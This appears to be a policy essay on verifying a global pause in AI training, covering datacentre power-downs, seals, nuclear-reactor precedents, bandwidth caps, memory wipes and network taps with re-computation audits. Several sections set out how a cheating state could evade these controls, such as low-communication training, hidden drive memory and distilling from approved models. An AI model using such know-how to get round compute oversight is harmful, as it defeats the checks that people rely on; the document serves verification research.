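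A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about one gigawatt-hour on H100s, whether it ran on a thousand chips or ten thousand. Diesel generators would burn about 240,000 litres of fuel to supply that energy, or around eight road tankers. Newer chips would need less because they do more calculation per unit of energy. Batteries are a smaller concern because they usually power a datacentre for only the minutes it takes the generators to start. With the grid and generators disconnected and the fuel tanks empty, the halls have no source of power large enough for such a run.

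Inspectors put seals on the racks, switchgear and cable ends. A seal is a tag or loop that visibly breaks or changes when someone opens whatever it closes. It can't prevent someone from reconnecting a rack between inspections, but it makes the reconnection difficult to hide. An ordinary seal reveals tampering only when an inspector next checks it. Since a large cluster could finish a forbidden run within days, its seals would have to send an electronic signal as soon as they break.

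Together, cameras and power meters rule out short, unobserved uses of the chips between inspectors' visits. The verifier would want its own meter on every power line into the building, and the prover would want to open up an identical meter to check that it measures only power. Cameras and meters sometimes fail, and when a camera stops working, the cause could be either a fault or a breach.

That is a good reason to keep inspectors at the site, where they can check in person. Scher and Thiergart argue that human access can often replace missing technology, and a power-down relies on such access more than most schemes do. An inspector who finds the racks cold and the seals intact can resolve the doubt about the camera within minutes, without asking the prover to reveal anything.

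Some evidence should come from outside the site. Satellites can photograph cooling fans and vapour, thermal sensors can detect the heat of a large site, and the grid operator's records show how much power flowed towards it. These checks are coarse. The thermal pixels of the American Landsat satellites, for example, are about 100 metres across, so one busy row of racks would probably go unnoticed. But outside observation can rule out a restart of most of the site, and it continues if the host government expels the inspectors.

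The remaining task is to keep the chips where they are. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes in total, which one or two lorries could carry. Inspectors can search or scan every vehicle that leaves, as inspectors did outside missile factories under the INF Treaty. This is easier than at a working datacentre, where staff constantly replace broken parts. Machines that are off seldom break, so removing any server needs an explanation.

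### Idle, busy and off

"Off" needs a more precise definition than "not in use", because idle chips still draw power. Suppose that each H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.35 kilowatts when idle. These are round numbers for comparison, and real sites vary with their equipment and the weather.

| State of a site with 100,000 H100s | Total power | Added by a hidden run on 1,000 chips |
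|---|---|---|
| All chips busy | 140 MW | Nothing, if it replaces permitted work |
| Half busy, half idle | 88 MW | 1 MW, or about 1% |
| All idle | 35 MW | 1 MW, or about 3% |
| Off, except lights, alarms and cameras | 0.5 MW | 1.4 MW, or about 280% |

A thousand chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The run wouldn't change total power use at a busy site, and at a half-busy one it would change it by less than a warm afternoon does through extra cooling. Once the site has been powered down, the same run would nearly quadruple its consumption. Small hidden workloads are therefore a serious problem for anyone monitoring a working datacentre through its electricity use, but a minor one after a power-down.

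Idle chips give much less assurance than powered-down ones, because they still draw 35 megawatts in this example and can start work in moments. If a party left its datacentres running but unused, the verifier would have to look for a change of a few per cent in power draw.

Even half a megawatt of remaining power could supply about 360 busy H100s, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 81 days. An agreement that allowed that much unexplained consumption would therefore leave room for a forbidden run. To prevent this, the lights, alarms and cameras should have a separate supply that cuts out above a low limit. With a limit of 20 kilowatts, the same run would take more than five years. Consumption that low can't be confirmed by satellite, so verifying it would require meters and inspectors on site.

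Heat and electricity both indicate how much energy a datacentre is using. Someone secretly running one would have to conceal both the heat it gives off and the power it brings in, so tampering with the meters would not be enough.

### Hard cases

Real datacentres are rarely as simple as this example. A cloud company may run a hospital's patient records and a bank's payments in the same building as its AI servers. Most such systems use ordinary processors, which American export controls already distinguish from AI chips, so inspectors could disconnect the AI racks and leave the rest running. But the building's total power draw would then be poor evidence that the AI servers are off. If the ordinary servers draw 20 megawatts, a thousand hidden H100s would add only 7%. The verifier would need separate meters for each hall, or the operator would have to move the AI servers to a building that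 can be shut down completely.

Some hospitals also use AI chips, for instance to read scans, and a small exemption may be the only humane way to treat them. It could follow the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, because that many chips would take years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But a thousand exempt hospitals could have 16,000 chips between them, so the exemption would need a national cap and rules against combining chips.

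A small datacentre isn't necessarily safe to leave out of a power-down. Scher and Thiergart warn that several datacentres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together over long-distance connections, and that inspectors may have to monitor relatively small sites. Powering down only the few dozen largest buildings would be quicker to arrange, but the chips still running elsewhere might be enough for a large training run.

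Military sites are harder to verify. They often have their own generators and a large legitimate demand for power, and a government will not let a rival's inspectors move freely around a command centre. The armed forces could instead remove their AI servers and hand them to inspectors at the gate, keeping the rest of the site closed. This can confirm that those servers are off, but not that they were the only ones. Another option is to allow limited inspections, with screens and covers over anything unrelated. Milton recounts that Britain held similar mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets, and suggests that British datacentres could host the equivalent for AI. Until someone runs such trials, it's hard to say how much access a defence ministry would accept, and an agreement might have to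 exempt a capped number of military chips that nobody can check.

A party could also move chips out of a datacentre before the inventory, since negotiations take months and a lorry can take the chips away in an afternoon. Negotiators could require each side to declare where its chips were on some date before the talks began, and then let inspectors check the declaration against paperwork from the factory to the rack. Barnett and colleagues consider tracking through manufacturers and distributors technically ready, and urge governments to start soon because the task gets harder with delay. This tracking has to happen outside the datacentre, because sealing a datacentre doesn't help inspectors find chips that have already left it.

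### Taking the chips away

All these measures leave working chips in place, beside the equipment needed to run them. A government could expel the inspectors and reconnect the power, and restarting would take far less time than building a new datacentre. Several proposals aim to make the pause harder to reverse.

The gentlest option is to remove parts that are slow to replace, such as the site's large transformers, and store them under joint guard. A stronger option is to move the servers that hold the chips. The 12,500 servers in the example weigh about 1,600 tonnes and could fit in a few ordinary warehouses, either in a remote part of the owner's territory or in a third country. If the servers stay in the owner's territory, the owner can still seize them, though it would have to transport and reinstall them in plain view. Storing them abroad gives better protection against seizure, but the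 owner must trust the host country to return about $3 billion worth of hardware. Perhaps the United States and China could each find a host that both of them trust, but no obvious candidate comes to mind.

Destroying chips is the easiest option to verify, because inspectors can match the serial numbers, watch the chips being shredded and not have to come back. But it affects countries unequally, since a country that can make its own chips recovers sooner than one that has to buy them. That is a reason to treat chips and factories together, as Scher and colleagues did when they considered scrapping both. Other countries can check that factories have shut, and Barnett and colleagues give this their highest readiness rating, based on satellite images and electricity monitoring.

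David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal and founded the campaign group Evitable, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that a moratorium on new datacentres isn't enough, because AI development depends on the chips, whatever building they are in. Krueger and 26 other researchers propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. These would also replace existing chips. A thief, a smuggler or a government that seized the new chips would be unable to use them to advance AI.

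Krueger's plan deals with the main weakness of a power-down, since a party that left the agreement would have few training chips to switch back on. It would also let people keep using AI. But it depends on inference-only replacement chips, which Barnett and colleagues put at "medium" readiness, meaning that they still need significant effort. New chips also usually take years to go from design to mass production. Until the replacements were available, the old chips would have to stay off or run under monitoring that isn't ready yet. The plan is therefore better as a second stage after a power-down than as a substitute for one.

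It would also require some of the trust that a power-down avoids. Inspectors would have to confirm that millions of new chips match the approved design and contain no hidden way to train models. Barnett and colleagues rate a similar check, on whether new chips contain the required governance mechanisms, as "low". The approved models would also have to exclude any that can do AI research, because running them could advance frontier AI even if the same chips did no training.

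An alternative to cutting the power is to build controls into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a white paper (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), describes a "Compute Pause Button" that includes limits on the total calculation a chip may perform, licences that it needs to keep working, and hardware that shuts down a cluster when it passes a threshold. These controls would work without an inspector at every datacentre. According to the white paper, the hardware changes in particular are not all ready to deploy. Even when they are, the verifier would have to trust that the prover, which has the chips and a state's resources, has not found a way round them. Cutting the power is cruder, but its main advantage for now is that it does not depend on these controls.

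### Reactors under seal

Governments have verified shutdowns of nuclear reactors before. In 1997 the United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement, which covered the reactors that had made plutonium for their weapons. The United States had already shut all 14 of its reactors, at Hanford and Savannah River, and Russia had shut ten of its 13. The agreement obliged both countries to keep those reactors shut. Monitors from each country fitted seals to the other's reactors and returned to check that nobody had restarted them.

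The three Russian reactors that were still running were the hardest to deal with, for much the same reason that mixed datacentres would be. They supplied heat and electricity to the Siberian cities of Seversk and Zheleznogorsk, so Russia couldn't just turn them off in winter. Together they also produced more than a tonne of plutonium a year, well over a hundred times the amount that the IAEA treats as significant. The two governments originally planned to convert the reactors' cores by the end of 2000 so that they would make very little plutonium. They abandoned that plan, and the United States instead helped pay for coal-fired plants to replace the reactors. Two of the reactors closed in 2008 and the last in 2010. In the meantime, the agreement barred Russia from using the new plutonium in weapons and let American monitors check the material in storage.

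The comparison with plutonium reactors is encouraging about the use of seals and visits, but less so about shutting down facilities that provide essential services. Three reactors took a decade longer to shut than planned, because people depended on them and replacements had to be in place first. The reactors were also an easier test of seals and visits than a compute pause would be. By 1997 both countries had far more plutonium than they needed and neither badly wanted more, whereas a party to a compute pause might believe that restarting would give it a decisive lead.

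North Korea had much stronger reasons to restart. In July 2007, under a deal with the United States and four other countries, it shut down the reactor at Yongbyon that produced its plutonium. Within days, IAEA inspectors confirmed that the reactor was shut down, as were the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel and three other facilities. They installed seals and cameras and stayed to watch. American experts then supervised the removal of equipment to make a restart take longer, and in June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television crews.

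The verification worked, in that everyone knew the reactor was off. But the wider agreement was failing, partly because of disagreement over how inspectors would check the rest of North Korea's nuclear activities. In September 2008, North Korea had the IAEA remove its seals from the separation plant and barred inspectors from it. It let them return the next month, after the United States took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. On April 14, 2009, North Korea ended all cooperation, and within two days the inspectors had removed their seals, turned off their cameras and left. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon the following month, and said later that year that it had finished separating the plutonium from its stock of used fuel.

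The expulsion was an unambiguous warning, but it didn't stop what followed. The physical changes to the site caused a longer delay than the seals did. Satellite images showed no signs that the reactor was running again until 2013, after engineers had built another way to cool it. A datacentre with its transformers removed would probably stay off longer than one with tape on its switches, though it would be unlikely to stay off for four years.

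In November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a new plant at Yongbyon for enriching uranium, which is another route to a bomb. They said it had 2,000 centrifuges. The plant was in a building that inspectors had monitored until April 2009. Hecker and others doubted that anyone could have built it so quickly without earlier work at a site that North Korea had never declared. The seals on the reactor could have stayed intact throughout that work, and the inspectors would have correctly reported that the reactor was off.

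A power-down also gives strong evidence about declared chips but none about undeclared ones. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, say that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large datacentres that states could declare, and Krueger thinks that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. For every ten million H100-equivalents, up to 100,000 would remain outside these controls by the first estimate and up to 10,000 by the second. Either amount could perform more than 10²⁴ FLOP within days, even in a country that had powered down every declared datacentre.

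## Letting datacentres run existing models while blocking training

Of the measures that might let datacentres run again after a power-down, limits on the data passing between groups of chips look closest to ready. They rely on the difference in traffic between training a large model, which moves huge weight updates between server racks, and inference, which mostly moves text.

### What crosses the cables

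A recent Nvidia rack has 72 chips connected by very fast links, which is enough to hold a complete copy of a large model. During inference, each rack can answer questions independently of the others.

During training, many racks each hold a copy of the model and process different examples. After every step, each rack has a gradient, which is a list of proposed adjustments, one per weight. The racks average their gradients before the next step to keep their copies identical. If a model has a trillion weights and each adjustment takes one byte, the gradient is a terabyte, and a step lasts perhaps ten seconds.

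Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compare the data traffic from training and running DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Sending and receiving a gradient every ten seconds during training, at two bytes per weight, takes about 260 gigabytes a second. When 72 chips serve the model to users, they produce at most about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chip per second. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 megabytes a second, less than a hundred-thousandth of the training traffic.

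They then measured the difference on four older chips in two servers. Training sent 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second. The models were small and the inference load was light, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much, but a gap this large leaves a lot of room for error.

### Removing one network and capping the other

An AI datacentre has two networks. The back-end network connects the racks and carries gradients during training. The front-end network carries prompts and answers, and occasionally a new model. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would have the operator physically remove the back-end network, and inspectors could check this by looking. Inference would mostly still work, as long as the software keeps each conversation's working data inside one rack.

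Removing the back-end network isn't enough, because the front-end one is fast too. Very roughly, a rack can send four terabytes a second over the first and one over the second. A terabyte gradient would then take a second instead of a quarter of a second, still well within a ten-second step. So the front-end network needs a cap that lets text through and holds gradients up. At 10 megabytes a second per rack, the sum is

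1,000,000 MB ÷ 10 MB/s = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

for one update. Ordinary training would run about 10,000 times slower, and a run of 100,000 steps would take three centuries.

The cap also slows some legitimate traffic. Loading a new trillion-weight model onto a rack would take the same 28 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the model is approved and then pass it on at full speed.

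The prototype limiter was software on the prover's servers, and its developers call it trivially spoofable. A serious version needs a device on the network cable. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the American startup Lucid Computing, suggests that each side could put its own limiter on the same line, so that defeating one would leave the other in place. Because a limiter only has to count bytes, the traffic can stay encrypted, which makes this method much less intrusive than most ways of checking what a chip is doing.

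### Training with rare updates

The 28-hour figure assumes that racks share a full gradient after every step. Researchers have spent several years finding ways not to, mainly so that people could train models across distant datacentres or over the internet. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Its basic version goes like this:

1. Every rack starts a round with the same weights, θ.
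2. Each rack trains alone for H steps on its own data and ends with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
3. Each rack works out how far its weights have moved, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The racks average all the Δᵢ, use the average to update θ, and start the next round.

The racks now communicate once every H steps, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this against their own monitor with H set to 500. Traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the training because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, and the alarm threshold was 1 megabyte a second. This is only mildly reassuring, because they ran a plain version of DiLoCo that did not compress its updates or spread them out.

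SparseLoCo compresses the updates. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes its use in training models of 8 billion and 72 billion weights over the internet. In the larger run, the software divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using two bits for the size of each change and twelve for its position. Each block's update therefore took 896 bits, compared with 131,072 uncompressed, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant kept the changes it hadn't sent and added them to the next round, so most of the information eventually reached the others.

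That run, reported in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), used 1.1 trillion tokens of text and at most 20 replicas (copies of the model training in parallel), averaging 16.9. Each replica had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and the replicas exchanged updates every 30 steps. By the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, the run took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the limit in the MIRI draft.

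The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary datacentre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data. Nobody trained the same 72-billion-weight model the normal way for comparison, so it's hard to say how much the compression reduced the model's quality.

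Suppose that the same method worked for a trillion weights. A compressed update would be about 27 gigabytes, and a rack limited to 10 megabytes a second would need 46 minutes to send it. The 30 steps before it would take five minutes. The rack therefore spends 51 minutes on five minutes' work, a slowdown of about ten. The verifier would probably want something nearer a thousand, at which point any hidden chips start to matter more than the declared ones. It could get there with a tighter cap:

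| Cap per rack | Time to send 1 TB uncompressed | Slowdown with Covenant-72B's method |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours | 1.7 times |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 10 times |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 90 times |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 900 times |

The figures in the right-hand column are rough and could be too high or too low. They include only uploads, but each Covenant-72B replica also downloaded every other replica's update. With 20 replicas and a 10-megabyte cap, those downloads would take more than 14 hours per round. Combining the updates outside the racks would avoid most of that time, so a cautious verifier shouldn't count on the delay.

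However, a cheater could communicate less often. With 300 steps between updates instead of 30, the slowdown at 10 megabytes a second drops from a factor of ten to a factor of two, but the model gets worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that replicas drift further apart over longer gaps, so the average of their updates becomes a poorer guide to where the weights should go. Nobody knows how much worse a frontier model would get.

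The number of replicas is the biggest unknown. If each rack is isolated behind its own cap, 100,000 chips make about 1,400 replicas, while Covenant-72B never had more than 20. With more replicas, each averaged update draws on more examples, and beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra examples hardly speed up learning. I expect a 1,400-rack version would waste a good deal of its hardware.

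Newer work has improved the method but has not tested it at close to that scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) lets replicas carry on when others are slow or broken, and it produced models about as good as normally trained ones. The team used about a thousand real chips and simulated failures among up to 2.4 million. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) sends each update while the next round of training is running. Its tests used models of up to half a billion weights and up to 16 workers. Overlapping communication with training can at best halve the total time, and under a 10-megabyte cap it would save only five of the 51 minutes. Neither method defeats a tight cap, but research is making caps easier to evade.

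### Models too big for one rack

Every DiLoCo replica must hold the entire model in memory, a weakness that helps the verifier. Training takes around 8 to 16 bytes of memory per weight, more than inference, because the optimiser (the part of the software that adjusts the weights) stores data of its own. A trillion-weight model needs 8 to 16 terabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.5 terabytes of its fastest memory, so the model just about fits. A much larger model has to be spread across several racks, so data must cross the capped cables during every training step.

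Lucid Computing bases its design on this. It caps each rack at a generous 125 megabytes a second and adds a router that sends every incoming request to a randomly chosen rack. Lucid then considers a model of 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate for today's frontier. Training it would fill the memory of at least 16 racks. Each token passes through all 16 and back, which takes 30 crossings between racks at about 32 kilobytes each, or roughly a megabyte in total. Only one rack in 16 holds the next part of the model, so on average a message must be sent 16 times to reach the right rack. That raises the traffic to about 16 megabytes per token, so the cap allows about eight tokens a second. An unrestricted rack would process 12,000, which makes the slowdown about 1,500 times, or 370 if a cheater can compress the traffic fourfold.

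Lucid estimates a slowdown factor with a central range of 1,000 to 10,000 and a conservative minimum of 350. An AI research tool generated the underlying analysis, and when Lucid published the design, it had not built the system or let anyone attack it. The slowdown could fall to about 25 if the operator decides which racks sit behind which router, so Lucid wants auditors to shuffle the racks at random from time to time.

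The design does little to stop the training of models that fit inside one rack, and Lucid doesn't claim that it does. At the speed Lucid assumes, a single rack could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days without sending data to any other rack. Under a threshold as low as MIRI's, each rack could break the rules by itself, however tight the cap on data sent between racks.

### Wiping the memory

A rack that trains in secret has to store what it has learned so far. If inspectors regularly wipe its memory and let the operator reload only approved models, that progress is lost. The cheater would have to send it back in under the bandwidth cap, and could send at most the cap multiplied by the time between wipes. At 10 megabytes a second, that is 864 gigabytes with daily wipes, 36 with hourly wipes and 3 with wipes every five minutes. Wipes are a serious problem for low-communication training because its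 updates, though individually small, change nearly every weight over many rounds, so restoring the model could mean sending the whole terabyte again.

The verifier needs proof that the prover has wiped everything, without having to trust the prover's machines. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments with a method called proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the machine expands it into enough random-looking data to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. If the machine returns the correct data every time, its memory can't be holding much besides this data.

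A prover could cheat by keeping the old data and recalculating each answer on request, so the verifier sets a time limit. Amodo allows one millisecond, in which its test processor could do about 40,900 of the necessary calculations. Amodo also arranges the data so that recreating any one answer takes at least 65,536 calculations. All the devices must be full at the same time, or the prover could move old data from one disk to another ahead of the wipe.

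Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and erased an attached drive and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and scaled them up to estimate that one GB200 tray, the drawer-sized server that slots into a rack, would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Disks are far slower. A one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill, so 15 terabytes would take around 24 hours. Amodo has not wiped a rack, although people often quote 24 hours as the time needed to do so. The figure comes from a single drive and assumes that the machine fills its disks one after another.

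The longer a wipe takes, the less often it can be done. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of a rack's working time. A 24-hour wipe could hardly happen more than once a week, and at 10 megabytes a second a cheater could send in six terabytes between wipes.

The wipe also misses some storage. Amodo hopes to get this below one gibibyte, about a billion bytes, by stripping down the operating system. But solid-state drives contain spare memory that the computer can't normally reach, and a determined state could reprogram the drives to use it. By one reading of Amodo's component estimates, a full rack would have about 110 terabytes of this spare memory, enough to hold several copies of a trillion-weight model in the middle of training.

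The obvious remedy is to keep disks out of the racks and load approved models from a shared store after each wipe. That would remove the slowest part of the job and the spare memory. Amodo also proposes filling drives in parallel, using the AI chips to generate the data, and wiping part of the system at a time. Another idea is to connect the racks' fast cables to servers that the verifier controls, which could write random data and read it back within minutes. Inspectors would then have to check that those cables led nowhere else. None of these ideas has published test results. Amodo lists its ideas as future work, and Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, still lists memory wipes among Amodo's current projects.

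### Video

Everything so far assumes that inference involves only text. Video files are large, so one worry is that caps would either shut down video services or have to be too loose to be useful.

The worry seems exaggerated for video models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin generated five-second clips and found that traffic stayed below one megabyte a second, because each clip takes the chips so long to compute. Still images came closer to the limit, at about 700 kilobytes a second. The clips were low-resolution and the cluster was tiny, but a bigger cluster would also have more computing to do for each clip.

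Models that take video as input are more of a problem. An AI agent that operates a computer may take in a constant stream of screen images, and a robot's controller would take in more. Lucid estimates that a rack needs 5 or 6 megabytes a second for incoming text and 30 to 60 for image-heavy work. A cap loose enough for image-heavy work would also let new weights in quickly, perhaps disguised as video. The parties could set separate caps for incoming and outgoing data, so that a rack generating video could send a lot and receive little. For models that take video as input, they could set aside a small group of racks with a looser cap and more inspectors. Neither option is attractive if most future AI work involves cameras and screens.

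### Inference for a hidden project

Declared chips that run only inference can still help train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a developer could generate the attempts on its declared chips and adjust the weights at a much smaller secret site. Only text and an occasional new version of the model would have to travel between them. Clymer concludes that limits on traffic alone might barely slow this kind of training.

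Frequent wipes would stop declared racks from generating answers to train a model elsewhere. The model improves during training, so the racks need new versions of it. At 100 kilobytes a second, even a small model of three gigabytes takes over eight hours to arrive, and a wipe every five minutes would leave time for only 30 megabytes. Wiping that often is well beyond what Amodo has shown to be possible, since its estimate is 43 minutes even without disks. Re-computation, which checks whether the answers leaving a rack came from an approved model, would also help against this scheme.

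Neither measure addresses a simpler version, in which the secret site sends ordinary questions to an approved model and trains its own model on the answers. Lucid estimates that one rack can generate about 100,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a thousand racks would need about three hours to generate as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on, with each rack sending well under a megabyte a second. The racks would run only the calculations the operator had declared. A model trained this way may not get far beyond the one that wrote the answers, although keeping only answers that pass some test can help. The secret site would still need its own chips for training, so the defence has to be finding those chips or checking who is requesting so much text.

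### How much time the limits would buy

The slowdown depends heavily on what the cheater is trying to do. For training a new model several times larger than today's, a slowdown by a factor of several hundred seems plausible, based on untested calculations. For a model that fits in one rack, a 10-megabyte cap probably slows the cheater by a factor of about ten, and possibly much less if the cheater accepts a worse model. Caps alone may do almost nothing to slow reinforcement learning that has help from a secret site. Fast, reliable wipes don't exist yet, but they would greatly increase the slowdown in the last two cases.

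Some of these measures could start soon. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install a software monitor within a couple of person-weeks. That might be enough for companies that want to reassure each other, but not for rival governments. Removing cables and fitting hardware limiters uses ordinary network equipment. Securing the buildings will probably take longest, since a limiter is useless if someone can run another cable round it or hide a wireless transmitter in a server. Lucid also wants web searches and program runs to take place outside the racks, so AI companies would have to rebuild some of their software. Lucid is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

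Clymer guesses that the stricter measures, such as wipes every few minutes, would take about a year to put in place and would then work for at least another year before developers found training methods that avoided them. Clymer assumes here that humans are doing the research at roughly their usual pace. The estimate doesn't cover research done by AI systems, and the approved models still running in the datacentres could be used to look for such methods.

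## Checking what the chips computed

Bandwidth caps and memory wipes slow secret training, but they don't show what a chip has computed. To find that out, someone has to compare its output with what the operator says the chip was doing. The most complete plan for doing this between hostile states is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which Naci Cankaya of MIRI circulated as a draft so that specialists would correct it. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each side is a government working with all its companies and has some of the world's best hackers.

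### One request, from cable to verdict

When a user asks a model a question, it travels over a cable in the front-end network to a group of a few hundred AI chips, and the answer leaves by the same cable. A splitter made of fused glass fibres sends a copy of the light in that cable to a network tap. The tap receives the question and answer mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic, and does not sort them.

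The tap calculates a hash of each stretch of traffic. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a longer piece of data, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier, who can't read the data from them. Each hash still commits the prover to the original data, because if the prover later presents different data, its hash won't match.

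The prover receives the same hashes through a second splitter. It recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. It then stores the traffic and keeps a log, or manifest, describing each stretch of traffic, including which model answered which request.

So far nobody has checked anything. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them down a one-way optical link to a sealed room inside the prover's datacentre. The room has at least three small computer clusters: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. The prover supplies the matching traffic, and each cluster works through the same steps:

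1. It hashes the traffic again and compares the result with the commitment.
2. It reconstructs the request and the answer, and checks them against the manifest.
3. It runs the declared model on the request and compares the new answer with the recorded one.
4. It checks whether the rules allow this work, for example whether the model is on an approved list.

The clusters then compare verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. If they found no problems, the result might be just the list of hashes they checked. The prover's equipment receives this message and resends it at a slightly random time, so that the verifier's cluster can't hide information in the timing or wavelength of the light. The verifier's cluster gets a copy of what was resent, so it can check that the prover hasn't changed the message.

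If the prover can't produce data that matches a commitment, it fails the check. If rerunning a computation gives a different answer from the recorded one, the result is more ambiguous, since the cause could be a false manifest, a technical fault or a hidden job. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation starts. The verifier can still learn something from the missing output, so a malicious cluster could leak information one bit at a time by failing on purpose. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

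Storing the traffic also lets the verifier re-examine old records later with better software, so a cheater has to evade detection by future tools as well as current ones.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. Many of the parts are already on sale. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and about 100 American telecoms providers use taps for lawful interception. But those taps don't have to withstand a hostile state that owns the building. Cankaya would fix the taps' logic in hardware, so that they have no software to hack. Nobody has yet built a fixed-hardware version of one important component, which removes hidden messages from the timing and labels of network traffic.

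The plan also fails if data can leave by another route, such as radio, sound or the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers can realistically hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second but not eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte gradient would take about 250 years to leak.

### How many calculations to check

Repeating every calculation would take a second datacentre. A cluster with 1% of the site's computing power, running ten times less efficiently because it has to imitate the prover's chips, could repeat about one in a thousand calculations.

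If the verifier checks a random fraction p of the recorded calculations, each false one escapes with probability 1 − p. All of k false ones escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at one in a thousand, this gives:

| False calculations (k) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
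| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A cheater who needs only one false calculation is very unlikely to be caught, but training takes a great many. Suppose a typical answer takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about one second on an H100 at full speed. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, split into pieces of that size, would require a billion false calculations, and the verifier would check about a million of them.

The verifier can check far fewer than one in a thousand calculations. Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the calculations were false. The number of checks is the same for a small site as for a large one.

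A small percentage of false answers can still be a large number. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of those is 17 million. At 10¹⁵ FLOP each, a cheater hiding that many false answers every day would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months. But it would have only a 5% chance of passing each day's audit, so its chance of passing every audit for two months is effectively zero.

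These figures assume that the pieces are small and that a check detects any false calculation it examines. If the prover could record a whole training run as one calculation, k would be one and the chance of detection would be 0.1%. If a check detected false calculations only half the time, the cheater could run about twice as many for the same risk.

The third assumption, that the record is complete, is the hardest to satisfy. A tap records only what crosses the cable, so it misses any job that runs inside the group of chips and sends nothing out. One remedy is to add up the work that the recorded jobs required and compare it with what the chips could have done. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, would want this accounting to cover more than 95% of all computation, unless frequent wipes or very strict re-computation were used instead. Clymer knew of no prototype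 that met any of these standards.

### Getting the same answer twice

Re-computation works best if the second run produces exactly the same answer as the first, which ordinary AI software doesn't guarantee. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant figures adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

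An AI chip divides each sum among many small processors and may combine their results in whatever order they finish. Because of rounding, the order can slightly change the total. Occasionally this changes the model's next word, and the rest of the answer then differs too. If the verifier accepts near misses, the prover can hide messages in the permitted differences. The clusters in the sealed room might also give different results even when no one has cheated.

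Deterministic software avoids this by fixing the order of every operation. DeepSeek uses such software in production training and reports minimal overhead, while the American company Thinking Machines reports an overhead of about 5%.

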